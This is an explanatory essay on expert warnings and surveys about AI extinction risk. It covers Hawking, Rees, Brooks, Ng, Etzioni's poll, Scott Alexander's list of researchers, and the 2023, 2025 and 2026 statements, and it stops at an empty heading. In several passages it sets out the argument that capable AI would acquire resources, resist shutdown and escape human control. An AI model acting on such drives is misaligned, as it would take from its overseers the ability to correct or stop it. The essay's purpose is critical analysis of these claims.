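# Expert Warnings and Surveys on AI Extinction Risk, and Whether It Matters Who Builds AI

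## What did Stephen Hawking and Martin Rees warn about?

Scientists disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity. The physicist Stephen Hawking said in 2014 that it could. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind today's AI, agrees, and in 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. Many other AI researchers think the danger is imaginary or too remote to plan for. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has also complained that the people who warn of it, among whom he named Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees, do not work on AI themselves.

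People still argue over whose opinion should count. In September 2026 a group of mathematicians wrote to Paul Nurse, president of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, urging the Society to declare an emergency over AI, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026). In the *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* they express "extreme concern" about the pace of development and add that none of them has any significant involvement with AI companies. Brooks sees distance from the work as a weakness, but the mathematicians presumably mention their distance from the companies because it shows that they have no financial stake in AI.

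### The terms and the argument

Extinction risk from AI is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. Permanent disempowerment means that humans survive but lose control of their future for good. Many surveys ask about both in a single question, so a respondent who gives a high probability doesn't necessarily think extinction is likely.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some programs already beat every human, but only at one task. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, Lord Tarassenko gave the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and distinguished such narrow systems from the general kind that the warnings concern (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

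Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It might lead to extinction, disempowerment or neither, since a system that nobody can stop may still do little damage. British officials now use this language. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who opened the January debate, quoted the government's AI Security Institute, which describes the worst case as a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". The House of Lords Library cites the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, on future systems that "may evade human oversight and control".

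P(doom) is an informal term for a person's stated probability of an AI-caused catastrophe. People mean different catastrophes and different time periods, so two people who both say "10%" may be making quite different claims.

The argument for the risk starts from the premise that human brains are physical things and nothing in physics makes them the upper limit of intelligence, so machines may one day exceed them. An AI system that is better than people at designing AI could improve itself or build a better successor, and the gap between AI and people might then widen fast. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption, so a capable system would tend to acquire resources and resist shutdown. Its makers might fail to give it the goals they intended, and might not notice. People would then be competing with a far more capable system for land, energy and materials,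 and could lose.

### Hawking, 2014 to 2018

In May 2014, Stephen Hawking and three co-authors wrote in the London newspaper The Independent that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. A science-fiction film prompted their article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, but the reasoning does not depend on the film. They argued for some of their claims and merely asserted others. They pointed out that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain. They also drew on the mathematician Irving Good, who observed in 1965 that machines with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve their own design. Such machines, they wrote, might outsmart financial markets, manipulate leaders and develop weapons that people cannot understand. They concluded that the long-term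 impact of AI depends "on whether it can be controlled at all".

The point about physics is a good one, but it gives no date and no reason to expect harm. Good's idea explains how a small lead could become a large one if each improvement makthe next one easier, but the article does not try to show that this would happen. It also gives no reason why machines that could do these things would do them to us. Instead, it offers a comparison with aliens. If they sent word that they would arrive in a few decades, we would not just leave the lights on and wait. That is a reason to prepare for something whose nature nobody knows, and preparation, mostly through more research, is all the article recommends.

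One of the co-authors was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The other two, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, are physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Russell is a builder of AI if the term includes anyone who does technical research or engineering on AI systems, in a company or a university. By that definition, a builder helped write the first of Hawking's well-known warnings. The four authors complain that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes studies the problem, and one institute they name is Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell were not quite disinterested, because they sat on its advisory board, as the University of Cambridge (2014) noted that month.

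Hawking's best-known remark on AI came in December 2014, when an interviewer asked about his new speech system, which contained a basic form of AI. He replied, in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". He said that AI would take off on its own and redesign itself ever faster, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, "couldn't compete, and would be superseded".

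This argument is weaker than the one in the May article. The contrast in speed is reasonable, but Hawking doesn't explain why a fast-improving machine would compete with people in the first place, and a species can be outclassed without dying out. He therefore asserts the end of the human race without supporting it. The BBC also asked Rollo Carpenter, who counts as a builder because he created the conversation program Cleverbot. He believed that we would "remain in charge of the technology for a decently long time", but he gave no argument for that either. He also said nobody could know whether a machine more intelligent than us would help us, sideline us or conceivably destroy us.

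Hawking gave his best arguments in his October 2015 answers to questions from Reddit users. The moderators had begun collecting questions in July, and Hawking chose which to answer and took his time, according to the introduction preserved in *Science AMA Series* (Hawking, 2023). *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints the exchanges about AI.

A teacher of AI wrote to Hawking that students kept bringing up the Terminator, but that the real danger was software with no motives, ruthlessly optimising a function that people had written. Hawking largely agreed. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he replied, and he compared humanity to ants in an anthill that an engineer floods to build a hydroelectric plant. The engineer bears the ants no grudge, but they are in the way. The comparison shows what kind of harm Hawking feared, but it isn't evidence that the harm is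 likely, because it assumes that the machine is vastly more powerful than we are and that its makers have failed to make it care about us.

A biologist then raised probably the best objection in the exchange. Living species compete because billions of years of selection have favoured those that reproduce. AI has no such history, so the biologist asked why we should expect it to compete with us for anything we have. Hawking granted the point about evolution and agreed that a designed system could in principle have any goal. But he cited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro for the claim that an extremely intelligent system will probably try to survive and acquire resources as a step towards whatever goal it has. Hawking concluded, mildly, that this "can cause problems for humans whose resources get taken away". His reply answers the biologist, since the tendency comes from having any goal at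 all, not from natural selection. It leaves open how strong the tendency would be and whether designers could limit it.

Hawking told another reader that AI researchers had no consensus on when human-level AI would arrive, so nobody should trust a person who claimed to know whether it would come within the reader's lifetime. The threshold that mattered to him was when AI becomes better than humans at designing AI. After that, he said, machines' intelligence might come to exceed ours by more than ours exceeds that of snails, though he didn't explain why the gap would be so large.

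In October 2016 Hawking spoke at the opening of another Cambridge institute, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* includes the transcript. He said he saw no deep difference between what a biological brain and a computer can achieve, so computers could in theory emulate human intelligence "and exceed it". His premise, if accepted, supports emulation, but the claim that computers could exceed human intelligence needs a further argument, such as the 2014 one about particles. He also warned of powerful autonomous weapons, new ways for the few to oppress the many, and an AI that might develop a will of its own in conflict with ours. He gave no support for this last claim, and a listener could easily have taken it as a warning about malice, a concern he had dismissed a year before. He concluded that powerful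 AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and that "we do not yet know which".

*Brief Answers to the Big Questions* appeared in October 2018, seven months after Hawking's death. His children helped complete it (Millard, 2018, *Stephen Hawking's final book offers brief answers to big questions*). The chapter on AI, *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, is largely a compilation of his earlier statements, so the book should not be counted as a new warning. The passages about particles and aliens come from 2014, the line about slow evolution from the BBC interview, the passages about ants and snails from Reddit, and others from the 2016 speech.

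The chapter contains two arguments that the earlier statements lack. Hawking sees no significant difference between how an earthworm's brain works and how a computer does, and he holds that evolution rules out any difference in kind between the worm's brain and ours, so computers can in principle match us. He also argues that if computers keep doubling their speed and memory every eighteen months, they will probably overtake humans in intelligence within a hundred years. The second argument is clearly flawed, because more speed and memory do not by themselves make a computer more intelligent. The chapter omits Omohundro's point about survival and resources, which is the strongest part of the Reddit answers.

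Hawking says repeatedly that we are in trouble if the goals of a superintelligent system do not match ours, and he told Reddit that learning to build beneficial AI might take decades. But he does not explain in any of the five statements why the system's makers would be likely to get its goals wrong, and he does not give a probability of extinction in any of them. The World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018) reports that his book names an asteroid collision, not AI, as the greatest threat to the Earth, and climate change as the more immediate one.

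### Rees

Martin Rees is a cosmologist, a former president of the Royal Society and for many years Britain's Astronomer Royal. He has been warning about technology for longer than Hawking did, though mostly about technologies other than AI. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk summarises his book *Our Final Century* (2003) as claiming that uncontrolled scientific advance leaves humans a 50 percent chance of surviving past 2100. *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving* (Yetman, 2026) revisited the figure in November 2026.

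In the book, Rees gave our present civilisation even odds of survival. This is not a p(doom) for AI, because the odds cover everything that might go wrong, including engineered disease and nuclear war, and because civilisation could collapse and leave a great many people alive.

In 2012 Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Hawking was on its advisory board, but he and Rees differed about AI. According to podcast notes posted by the Centre, an interviewer asks Rees why he considers AI one of the foremost existential risks, though Rees's own statements are much less alarmed than that question implies.

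Rees's general worry is about networks. In *A Christmas message from Martin Rees* (Rees, 2015), he listed electricity grids, air traffic control, international finance and just-in-time delivery, and feared a rare but catastrophic breakdown like that of the banks in 2008, with supermarket shelves empty within days. When *On the Future* came out in 2018, he also worried that people might cause such a breakdown on purpose. He told an interviewer that technology now lets a handful of bad actors do harm on a global scale, and that societies are "more brittle now and less tolerant of disruption" (Salon, *British astrophysicist warns humanity has 50 percent chance of surviving*, 2018). Deliberate harm is hard to prevent because the technology is hard to monitor. In *Martin Rees Q&A* (Tucker, 2019), he said that international inspectors can check on nuclear programmes, but rules on cyber and biological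 technology will be more like drug or tax laws, which governments fail to enforce globally.

Rees discussed AI in the House of Lords in July 2023, two months after the extinction statement had made headlines. Talk of human extinction "may be scaremongering", said Rees (2023), in *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate*, but the misuse or malfunction of AI could threaten society on the scale of a pandemic. "My concern is not so much the science-fiction ...", he said. He was more concerned about dependence on interconnected networks whose failure could spread around the world. He wanted algorithms to be tested thoroughly before wide use, as regulators require for drugs. He did not dismiss superintelligence outright, though, and told the Lords it was still uncertain whether autonomous robots would turn out to be "idiot savants" or would show wide-ranging superhuman intelligence.

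Rees has since become firmer in his skepticism. The show notes of the podcast Keen On America describe him as "very skeptical" about an AI takeover and more afraid of network collapse and of pathogens from small, unmonitored laboratories. In *Μάρτιν Ρις*, a mid-2026 interview with Andriotakis for the Greek newspaper Kathimerini, Rees said he did not believe AI would ever reach the singularity, the runaway self-improvement that Hawking took from Good. He expected computers to grow ever more powerful at calculation, but said it was not at all obvious that they would interact with the real world as the futurist Ray Kurzweil imagines. He called the idea that this would end in the destruction of everything pure science fiction. The greatest immediate danger, he said, was excessive dependence on global networks controlled by AI, where a malfunction or sabotage could spread through the whole system.

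Rees fears the failure or misuse of systems we depend on, and gives takeover little credence. He and Hawking disagree about what superhuman computation would lead to. Rees accepts that machines will out-calculate us, and welcomes this for string theory, which works in ten dimensions. But he doubts that it will make them effective in the physical world, where Hawking imagined them out-inventing researchers and out-manipulating leaders. Rees gives no argument for this doubt, so it is about as unsupported as Hawking's remark to the BBC. His fear of network failure is better supported, because it follows from how cities get their food and power and holds whether or not superintelligence ever arrives. He describes cities without electricity and the collapse of social order, perhaps worldwide, which would be terrible but would leave survivors and so fall short of extinction.

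Rees does think machines may eventually replace us. He told Andriotakis that whether we should welcome being supplanted by very intelligent electronic robots depends largely on whether they are conscious. He said we ought to welcome it if they could appreciate the universe even better than we can, but he had not made up his mind. In *Curtains For Us All?*, Rees expects the change to begin with settlers on Mars who alter their own bodies and perhaps merge with machines, which would make the succession slow and at least partly voluntary. An opinion poll that asked only whether humans will still exist in the far future might still count him among the pessimists.

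### Musk, Gates, Wozniak, Bostrom and the open letter of January 2015

Other famous people who did not build AI gave similar warnings at about the same time. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, called AI "our biggest existential threat", as the BBC reported alongside Hawking's interview. Musk helped found the AI company OpenAI a year later. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book-length version of the argument about goals and control that Hawking gave in a few lines. In his last book, Hawking describes the views of Bill Gates of Microsoft and Steve Wozniak of Apple only vaguely, saying that they "echoed my concerns".

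In January 2015, Hawking, Musk and many AI experts signed an open letter drafted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit on whose scientific advisory board both Hawking and Musk sat. The signatories recommended more research to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial", and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They emphasised the possible benefits, including the end of disease and poverty, and asked for work on how to avoid the pitfalls. They did not predict extinction, put a probability on it or ask anyone to stop building AI, though people often cite the letter as part of the same alarm. Hawking writes in *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?* that, for the public, the letter was meant to be "informative but not alarmist". A researcher who thought there was no risk of extinction could have signed it in good conscience, so a signature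 is weak evidence that the signatory feared extinction.

A second letter, from July 2015, is easy to confuse with the first. It urged a ban on autonomous weapons and did not concern machines escaping human control on their own. Its best-known signatories were Musk, Wozniak and Hawking. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and about 1,000 researchers in AI and robotics also signed it, according to the press report that the moderators quote in Hawking's *Science AMA Series*.

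## Was it ever true that the people who warn do not build AI?

It was true of the most famous people who warned, but never of everyone. Hawking, Rees, Musk and Gates were not AI researchers, and most of the public heard the warnings from them. But Alan Turing, who laid the mathematical foundations of computing, spoke of machines taking control as early as 1951, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell co-wrote Hawking's first article on the subject.

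### What Brooks and Ng said

Rodney Brooks made the objection most bluntly in July 2017, when he said that people who warn about AI "share a common thread: they don't work in artificial intelligence themselves". He added that "we know how hard it is to get anything to work at product level", as quoted in Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*. Brooks is a former director of the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a co-founder of iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He was speaking at a robotics event held at MIT by the technology news site TechCrunch, two days after Musk had called AI the biggest risk that civilisation faces and asked for regulation before it was too late. The Argentine newspaper El Cronista, reporting on TechCrunch's interview, has Brooks naming Hawking, Rees and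 Musk. Rees is an odd choice, since his views on AI takeover are much closer to Brooks's than to Hawking's.

Brooks claimed that the people who warn about AI do not work on it, and argued for discounting them because people who do work on it know how hard it is. Even if no builder had ever warned, the outsiders might still have been right. The difficulty of the work might also be a good reason to relax even if many builders had warned.

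Andrew Ng made much the same case. He had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, a 2015 interview, he speaks for "those of us shipping AI technology" and says he sees no realistic path from present work to the dangers that Musk and Hawking describe. His best-known line is from a San Francisco conference in March 2016, where he said, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars," according to Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. He added in a written answer, *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, that we have not even landed on the planet yet. In 2017 he was still using the comparison, and he told an audience at Stanford's business school that AI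 might take hundreds or thousands of years to become sentient, if it ever did (Stanford GSB, 2017).

Mars would have a problem if enough people lived there, so Ng's comparison depends on the word "today". It also depends on the problem being one that people can leave until it arrives. Overpopulation builds up visibly over generations, and settlers who noticed it could have fewer children. People who fear superintelligence think that the last stretch of its development could be fast and that nobody could undo a mistake. They may be wrong, but Ng's comparison assumes that they are without giving a reason.

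Ng also criticized fears of evil and sentient machines, but Hawking had told Reddit users that these were not the danger he had in mind. Ng's other complaint was that talk of evil AI drew attention away from the jobs that ordinary AI would destroy, which could be true whatever the risk of extinction.

### Who had warned by 2017

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing assumed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible. He expected that they would soon surpass us, and concluded: "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control". He predicted a loss of control but didn't say whether humans would survive it. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener described the problem of giving an objective to a machine that pursues it more cleverly than the people who chose it. Irving Good,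 who had worked with Turing during the war and helped build some of the first computers, published his argument about runaway self-improvement in 1965.

These three show that the worry did not start with outsiders to computing. But they are weaker evidence against Brooks than they seem. Turing spoke before the field of AI had a name, and none of the three had yet lived through the decades in which AI researchers promised a great deal and delivered little. If experiencing failure teaches builders to be calm, these pioneers had not yet had that experience. Researchers who warned after those decades are better counterexamples.

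The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander collected some of them in May 2015, in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. A run of articles with the same message as Brooks's had annoyed him. Popular Science had said that "genuine" AI researchers were not worried about superintelligence, and other writers kept quoting the same few sceptics, Ng among them. Alexander included only senior professors and well-respected industry scientists in AI and machine learning who had each made several strong statements supporting a near-term singularity, extreme risk from superintelligent AI, or both. He listed ten people besides Turing and Good.

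| Researcher | Work in AI | What Alexander cites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stuart Russell | Co-author of the standard textbook | Capable systems with the wrong values could cause "perhaps even species-ending problems" |
| David McAllester | Machine learning, language, planning | Self-improving machines would pose an "incredibly dangerous scenario" |
| Shane Legg | Co-founder of DeepMind | A superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power; risks become practical after human-level AI, which he expected in the mid-2020s |
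| Steve Omohundro | Machine learning and machine vision | Advanced systems will tend to share certain basic drives, which designers must understand |
| Richard Sutton | Co-author of the most-used textbook on reinforcement learning | Future AIs "will not be under our control" |
| Murray Shanahan | Cognitive robotics | A bookseller's summary of his book, which calls the singularity both a threat and an opportunity |
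| Jürgen Schmidhuber | Neural networks | Russell's concerns "seem reasonable" |
| Marcus Hutter | Theory of reinforcement learning | The value of an individual life might suddenly drop |
| Andrew Davison | Robot vision | Superhuman AI might come within 20 to 30 years; he is not among the great optimists |
| Hans Moravec | Robotics | Robots will overtake us as our evolutionary heirs, which he welcomes |

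Four examples are enough to refute the claim that the people who warn about AI do not build it. Russell, McAllester, Legg and Sutton had all done serious technical work on AI and had said publicly that advanced AI would be dangerous or would escape human control. Legg also acted on his concern. According to Alexander, he and his co-founders made an AI ethics board a condition of selling DeepMind to Google.

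The list doesn't show that ten leading researchers feared extinction. In the passages Alexander quotes, only Russell mentions the end of the species. Alexander also included anyone who expected a singularity soon, whether or not it worried them, which is why Moravec is on the list. The quotation from Good covers only the speed of the intelligence explosion. Alexander leaves out the warning that comes next, Good's proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

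The list also does not show how common such views were. Alexander accused journalists of cherry-picking sceptics, then openly picked believers in response. He named ten people in a field of thousands, and the rest could have had almost any level of concern. One of his readers, Harald K, wrote that surprisingly many astrophysicists believe there is or was life on Mars, but that people who hope for that are more likely to become astrophysicists. Some AI researchers may likewise have believed in superintelligence before they built anything, in which case their work did not persuade them. Alexander replied that nobody should dismiss researchers as biased while also dismissing outsiders as ignorant, since that rules out trusting anyone. Another reader answered, fairly, that both groups could be untrustworthy for different reasons.

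Alexander thought the sceptics and the worried hardly disagreed. He quoted Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory and probably the most vocal sceptic, who said that people should give some thought to an AI uprising and take some precautions, even if it was very unlikely and distant. The worried mostly wanted a few good people to start on the problem. I think Alexander was right about policy in 2015, when neither side was asking for much, but two people can support the same small research programme while one thinks disaster quite likely and the other thinks it nearly impossible.

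Brooks soon gave up the factual claim, though he didn't say so. In a September essay, Brooks (2017) criticised an AI researcher, whom he declined to name, for arguing at one of the field's main conferences a few weeks earlier that machines might pursue goals that do not match human values. He explained that researchers come across an interesting problem and use "their well known voices" to promote it as urgent, after which "AI hangers-on" turn it into a threat to mankind. On this account the warning starts with people who work on AI, and Brooks was now questioning their judgement, which is a different objection from the one he made in July.

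### Etzioni's poll and the reply

A few builders who warn might still be eccentrics, so it matters what the rest of the field thought. Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, tried to find out. In March 2016, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows. The AAAI elects fellows for significant work, usually sustained over at least ten years. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the only question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

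Eighty fellows replied, or 41 percent of those asked. None chose the next 10 years, 6 (7.5 percent) chose the next 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5 percent) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25 percent) chose never.

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under a headline saying that experts do not think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He reached that conclusion by treating anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and so counted 92.5 percent of the fellows as unworried.

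The political scientist Allan Dafoe, then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, but not whether it would be dangerous. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, so Etzioni had counted one of the world's best-known worried researchers as evidence that researchers were not worried. Dafoe and Russell also pointed out that nobody ignores climate change just because the worst of it is more than 25 years off.

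Dafoe and Russell were right on the main point. An estimate of when superintelligence will arrive doesn't show whether a person thinks it is dangerous, and Russell himself gave a late date while worrying about the risk. They were also right to reject Etzioni's complaint that prophets of doom forget the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. They replied that an engineer who studies meltdowns has not forgotten that nuclear power stations make electricity.

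Etzioni was right that hardly any of these researchers expected superintelligence soon, and the public, which had been reading about killer robots, needed to hear it. The 20 fellows who answered "never" also support him better than Dafoe and Russell acknowledged, because someone who thinks superintelligence will never exist has no reason to fear it. A person who picks a date from a short list of options may still have serious doubts, so Etzioni could not as easily have written, as Dafoe and Russell joked, that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

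Their own figure combines two very different outcomes. They cited Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, in which more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". An outcome that is bad on balance need not involve extinction. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) gives averages from what appears to be the same survey, with 8 percent for existential catastrophe and 40 percent for "on balance good". So the typical respondent expected things to go well but still saw some chance of disaster, which fits neither Etzioni's headline nor the idea that leading researchers expected extinction.

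Etzioni replied in November 2016. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he noted that all three thought the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He wrote that "time will tell" about their remaining differences, but he did not defend the inference that superintelligence is no threat because it is far off.

### What the difficulty of building AI can tell us

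Brooks's reason can be sound even though his factual claim is wrong. He explained it at more length in a 2014 blog post, where he wrote that we would be "spectacularly lucky" to have AI with the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years. His best example was flight. People have had winged aircraft for more than a century, but nobody managed to land one on a branch, as birds do, until recently. Faster computers helped, but engineers first had to work out the mathematics of stalling wings. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks, as Hawking did in his last book, that computers will overtake us just because they keep getting faster.

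MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) accepts the example as entirely correct but denies that it settles much. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Berkeley non-profit that exists to work on the dangers of advanced AI, so it has an interest in the answer, though its argument is easy to check. The difficulty of building a technology directly affects how soon it arrives, but how much harm it does on arrival is a separate question. To conclude from the difficulty that AI will be safe, Brooks would also need to show that a system that took a long time to build will be easier to control.

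If it is hard to get AI to work at product level, it is presumably also hard to get a very capable system to do exactly what its makers intended, which may be a reason for more concern, not less. MIRI suggests that learning that general AI was 200 years away would be little comfort if safe general AI were 250 years away. The numbers are made up, but the worry is reasonable, because engineers usually secure a technology only after they have got it working.

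Builders may also be no better than others at judging the timing. Brooks cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about human-level AI, which found no difference between those of experts and those of non-experts. He concluded that everyone was guessing, and then told his readers to relax. Sotala commented that the study didn't justify that confidence, because human-level AI might come soon or might take a very long time. If experts guess no better than anyone else, their predictions that it is far off are no more reliable than other people's.

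Dafoe and Russell recount that in September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist in the world, dismissed the extraction of energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that a great builder can be badly wrong about what is feasible, but people remember it because Rutherford was wrong. People have predicted flying cars for decades, and the engineers who doubted them have been right so far.

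The difficulty of building AI does reduce the danger in some cases. If superintelligence is so hard that nobody ever builds it, it poses no risk. If progress is slow and every step takes years of engineering, people will probably see weaker systems go wrong first and learn from them. Brooks relied on a similar idea in his 2017 essay when he argued that no program could become clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal without also understanding the trouble it was causing. This does not refute Russell's argument, because a system can understand that people object and still have no goal that gives their objections any weight. But Brooks may be right that developers would notice such a system in its cruder versions and would not keep making it more powerful. That is a claim about how companies behave, and knowing how hard robots are to build helps only a little in judging it.

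Brooks also complained that his opponents treat future AI as magic. When he doubts that it would be dangerous, they tell him that he doesn't grasp how powerful it will be, and since nobody knows how to build it, nobody can prove them wrong. This is a fair complaint about some of the people who worry about AI. But if the properties of such a system are unknown, as he says, we also can't know that it would be safe.

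In January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and he has scored them every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that they had held up well and had been, if anything, a little too optimistic. He had expected a new "next big thing" in AI no earlier than 2023, but did not foresee that it would be large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He thinks AI is now at "peak popular hype", the craziest he has seen in fifty years. He wants other mechanisms to constrain language models, because on their own they produce things that only sound like answers. In a mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) kept his forecast that no robot before 2050 will understand humans as a six-year-old does.

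Brooks's record is respectable, and people should listen when he says that a robot will take longer than its maker promises. But the record is about timing, and he could get every date right and still be wrong about what a superintelligent system would do.

Progress in 2025 and 2026 has weakened the argument from difficulty, even as an argument about timing. In 2017 Brooks supported it by pointing out that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. That is no longer true, and he now credits coding assistants with "real progress", though in a narrow field. His case remains much stronger for robots that must cope with stairs and clutter, but Good and Hawking were worried about machines that improve their own design, and writing software matters more for that than physical skill.

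## Which builders of AI now warn of extinction, and can their motives be trusted?

Many people who build AI now warn that it could kill everyone. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and researchers at the companies that train the most capable models. Other builders, most famously Yann LeCun, think the danger is very small. People on both sides have money and reputations at stake, but those who warn have such different interests that self-interest can't explain all of the warnings.

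### The statements of 2023 and 2025

Hinton worked for decades on neural networks, the method behind today's AI, while most of his field thought them a dead end. In May 2023, aged 75, he left Google after ten years there. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how this affected the company, and that Google had acted responsibly. He had also stopped believing that machines more intelligent than people were at least 30 years away.

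On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a ..." Hinton's name came first on the list of signatories. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also names the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei) as signatories, but not Meta's leaders.

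The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists its signatories' job titles, so they can be sorted roughly by occupation. Of the first 690 or so names on the list as it stood in October 2024, about 310 are labelled "AI Scientists". Around 120 of them worked for Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta or xAI, and most of the others held university posts. The remaining 380 or so are labelled "Other Notable Figures" and include physicists, philosophers, executives, a former prime minister of Nepal and the musician Grimes. The labels are loose. A director of marketing science at Meta counts as an AI scientist, while Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, does not.

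Signing the statement meant taking extinction seriously as a possibility, not necessarily thinking it likely. Martin Rees signed, and in July 2023 he told the House of Lords that talk of extinction might be scaremongering. Someone who put the risk at one in a thousand could also have signed, since governments prepare for many unlikely disasters. The statement also committed nobody to any action, which probably helps explain why company heads were willing to sign it.

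The Future of Life Institute, which had drafted the open letter of January 2015, asked for much more in its Statement on Superintelligence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates the launch to 22 October 2025. The signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that people can build it safely and control it, and the public strongly supports it. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did Hawking's co-author Frank Wilczek. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories.

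The demand is stronger than the one in 2023, but a signature on it is weaker evidence that the signatory fears extinction. The Institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists job losses, lost freedoms and threats to human dignity before extinction, and any of these might have moved the bishops, actors and politicians who signed. Hardin names no current head of a frontier laboratory among the signatories. A company loses little by agreeing that extinction would be bad, but a prohibition would end the project its investors have funded.

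### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk that progress "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not mention extinction.

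It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, all of them at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By early August there were 1,324 (Willison, 2026). The copy of the launch-day list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, but also a recruiter and several people in sales, so not all of them were builders.

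The signers are a small fraction of each company's employees. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reprints a rough calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn and got 9.8 percent for Anthropic, 3.3 percent for OpenAI and 1.9 percent for Google and DeepMind. The other employees may disagree, may not have seen the letter, or may prefer to keep quiet. Nearly a quarter of the first 1,134 signers were anonymous, even though Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

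Those who commented had different reasons for signing. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". His colleague Dean Ball didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Vie McCoy, also at OpenAI, opposes stopping and looks forward to "a thousand beautiful futures". Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the text used phrases such as "emerging risks", which could refer either to today's security breaches or to the end of humanity. thezvi agreed that the wording was ambiguous, but defended it as necessary to get so many signatures.

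The 2023 statement and the 2026 letter also overlap too much to count as separate bodies of evidence. At least eight of the first twelve people on the July list had already signed in 2023. Two of them, Dawn Song and Anca Dragan, were Berkeley professors when they first signed, but by 2026 Song was a vice-president at Meta and Dragan at Google.

### The warnings of September 2026

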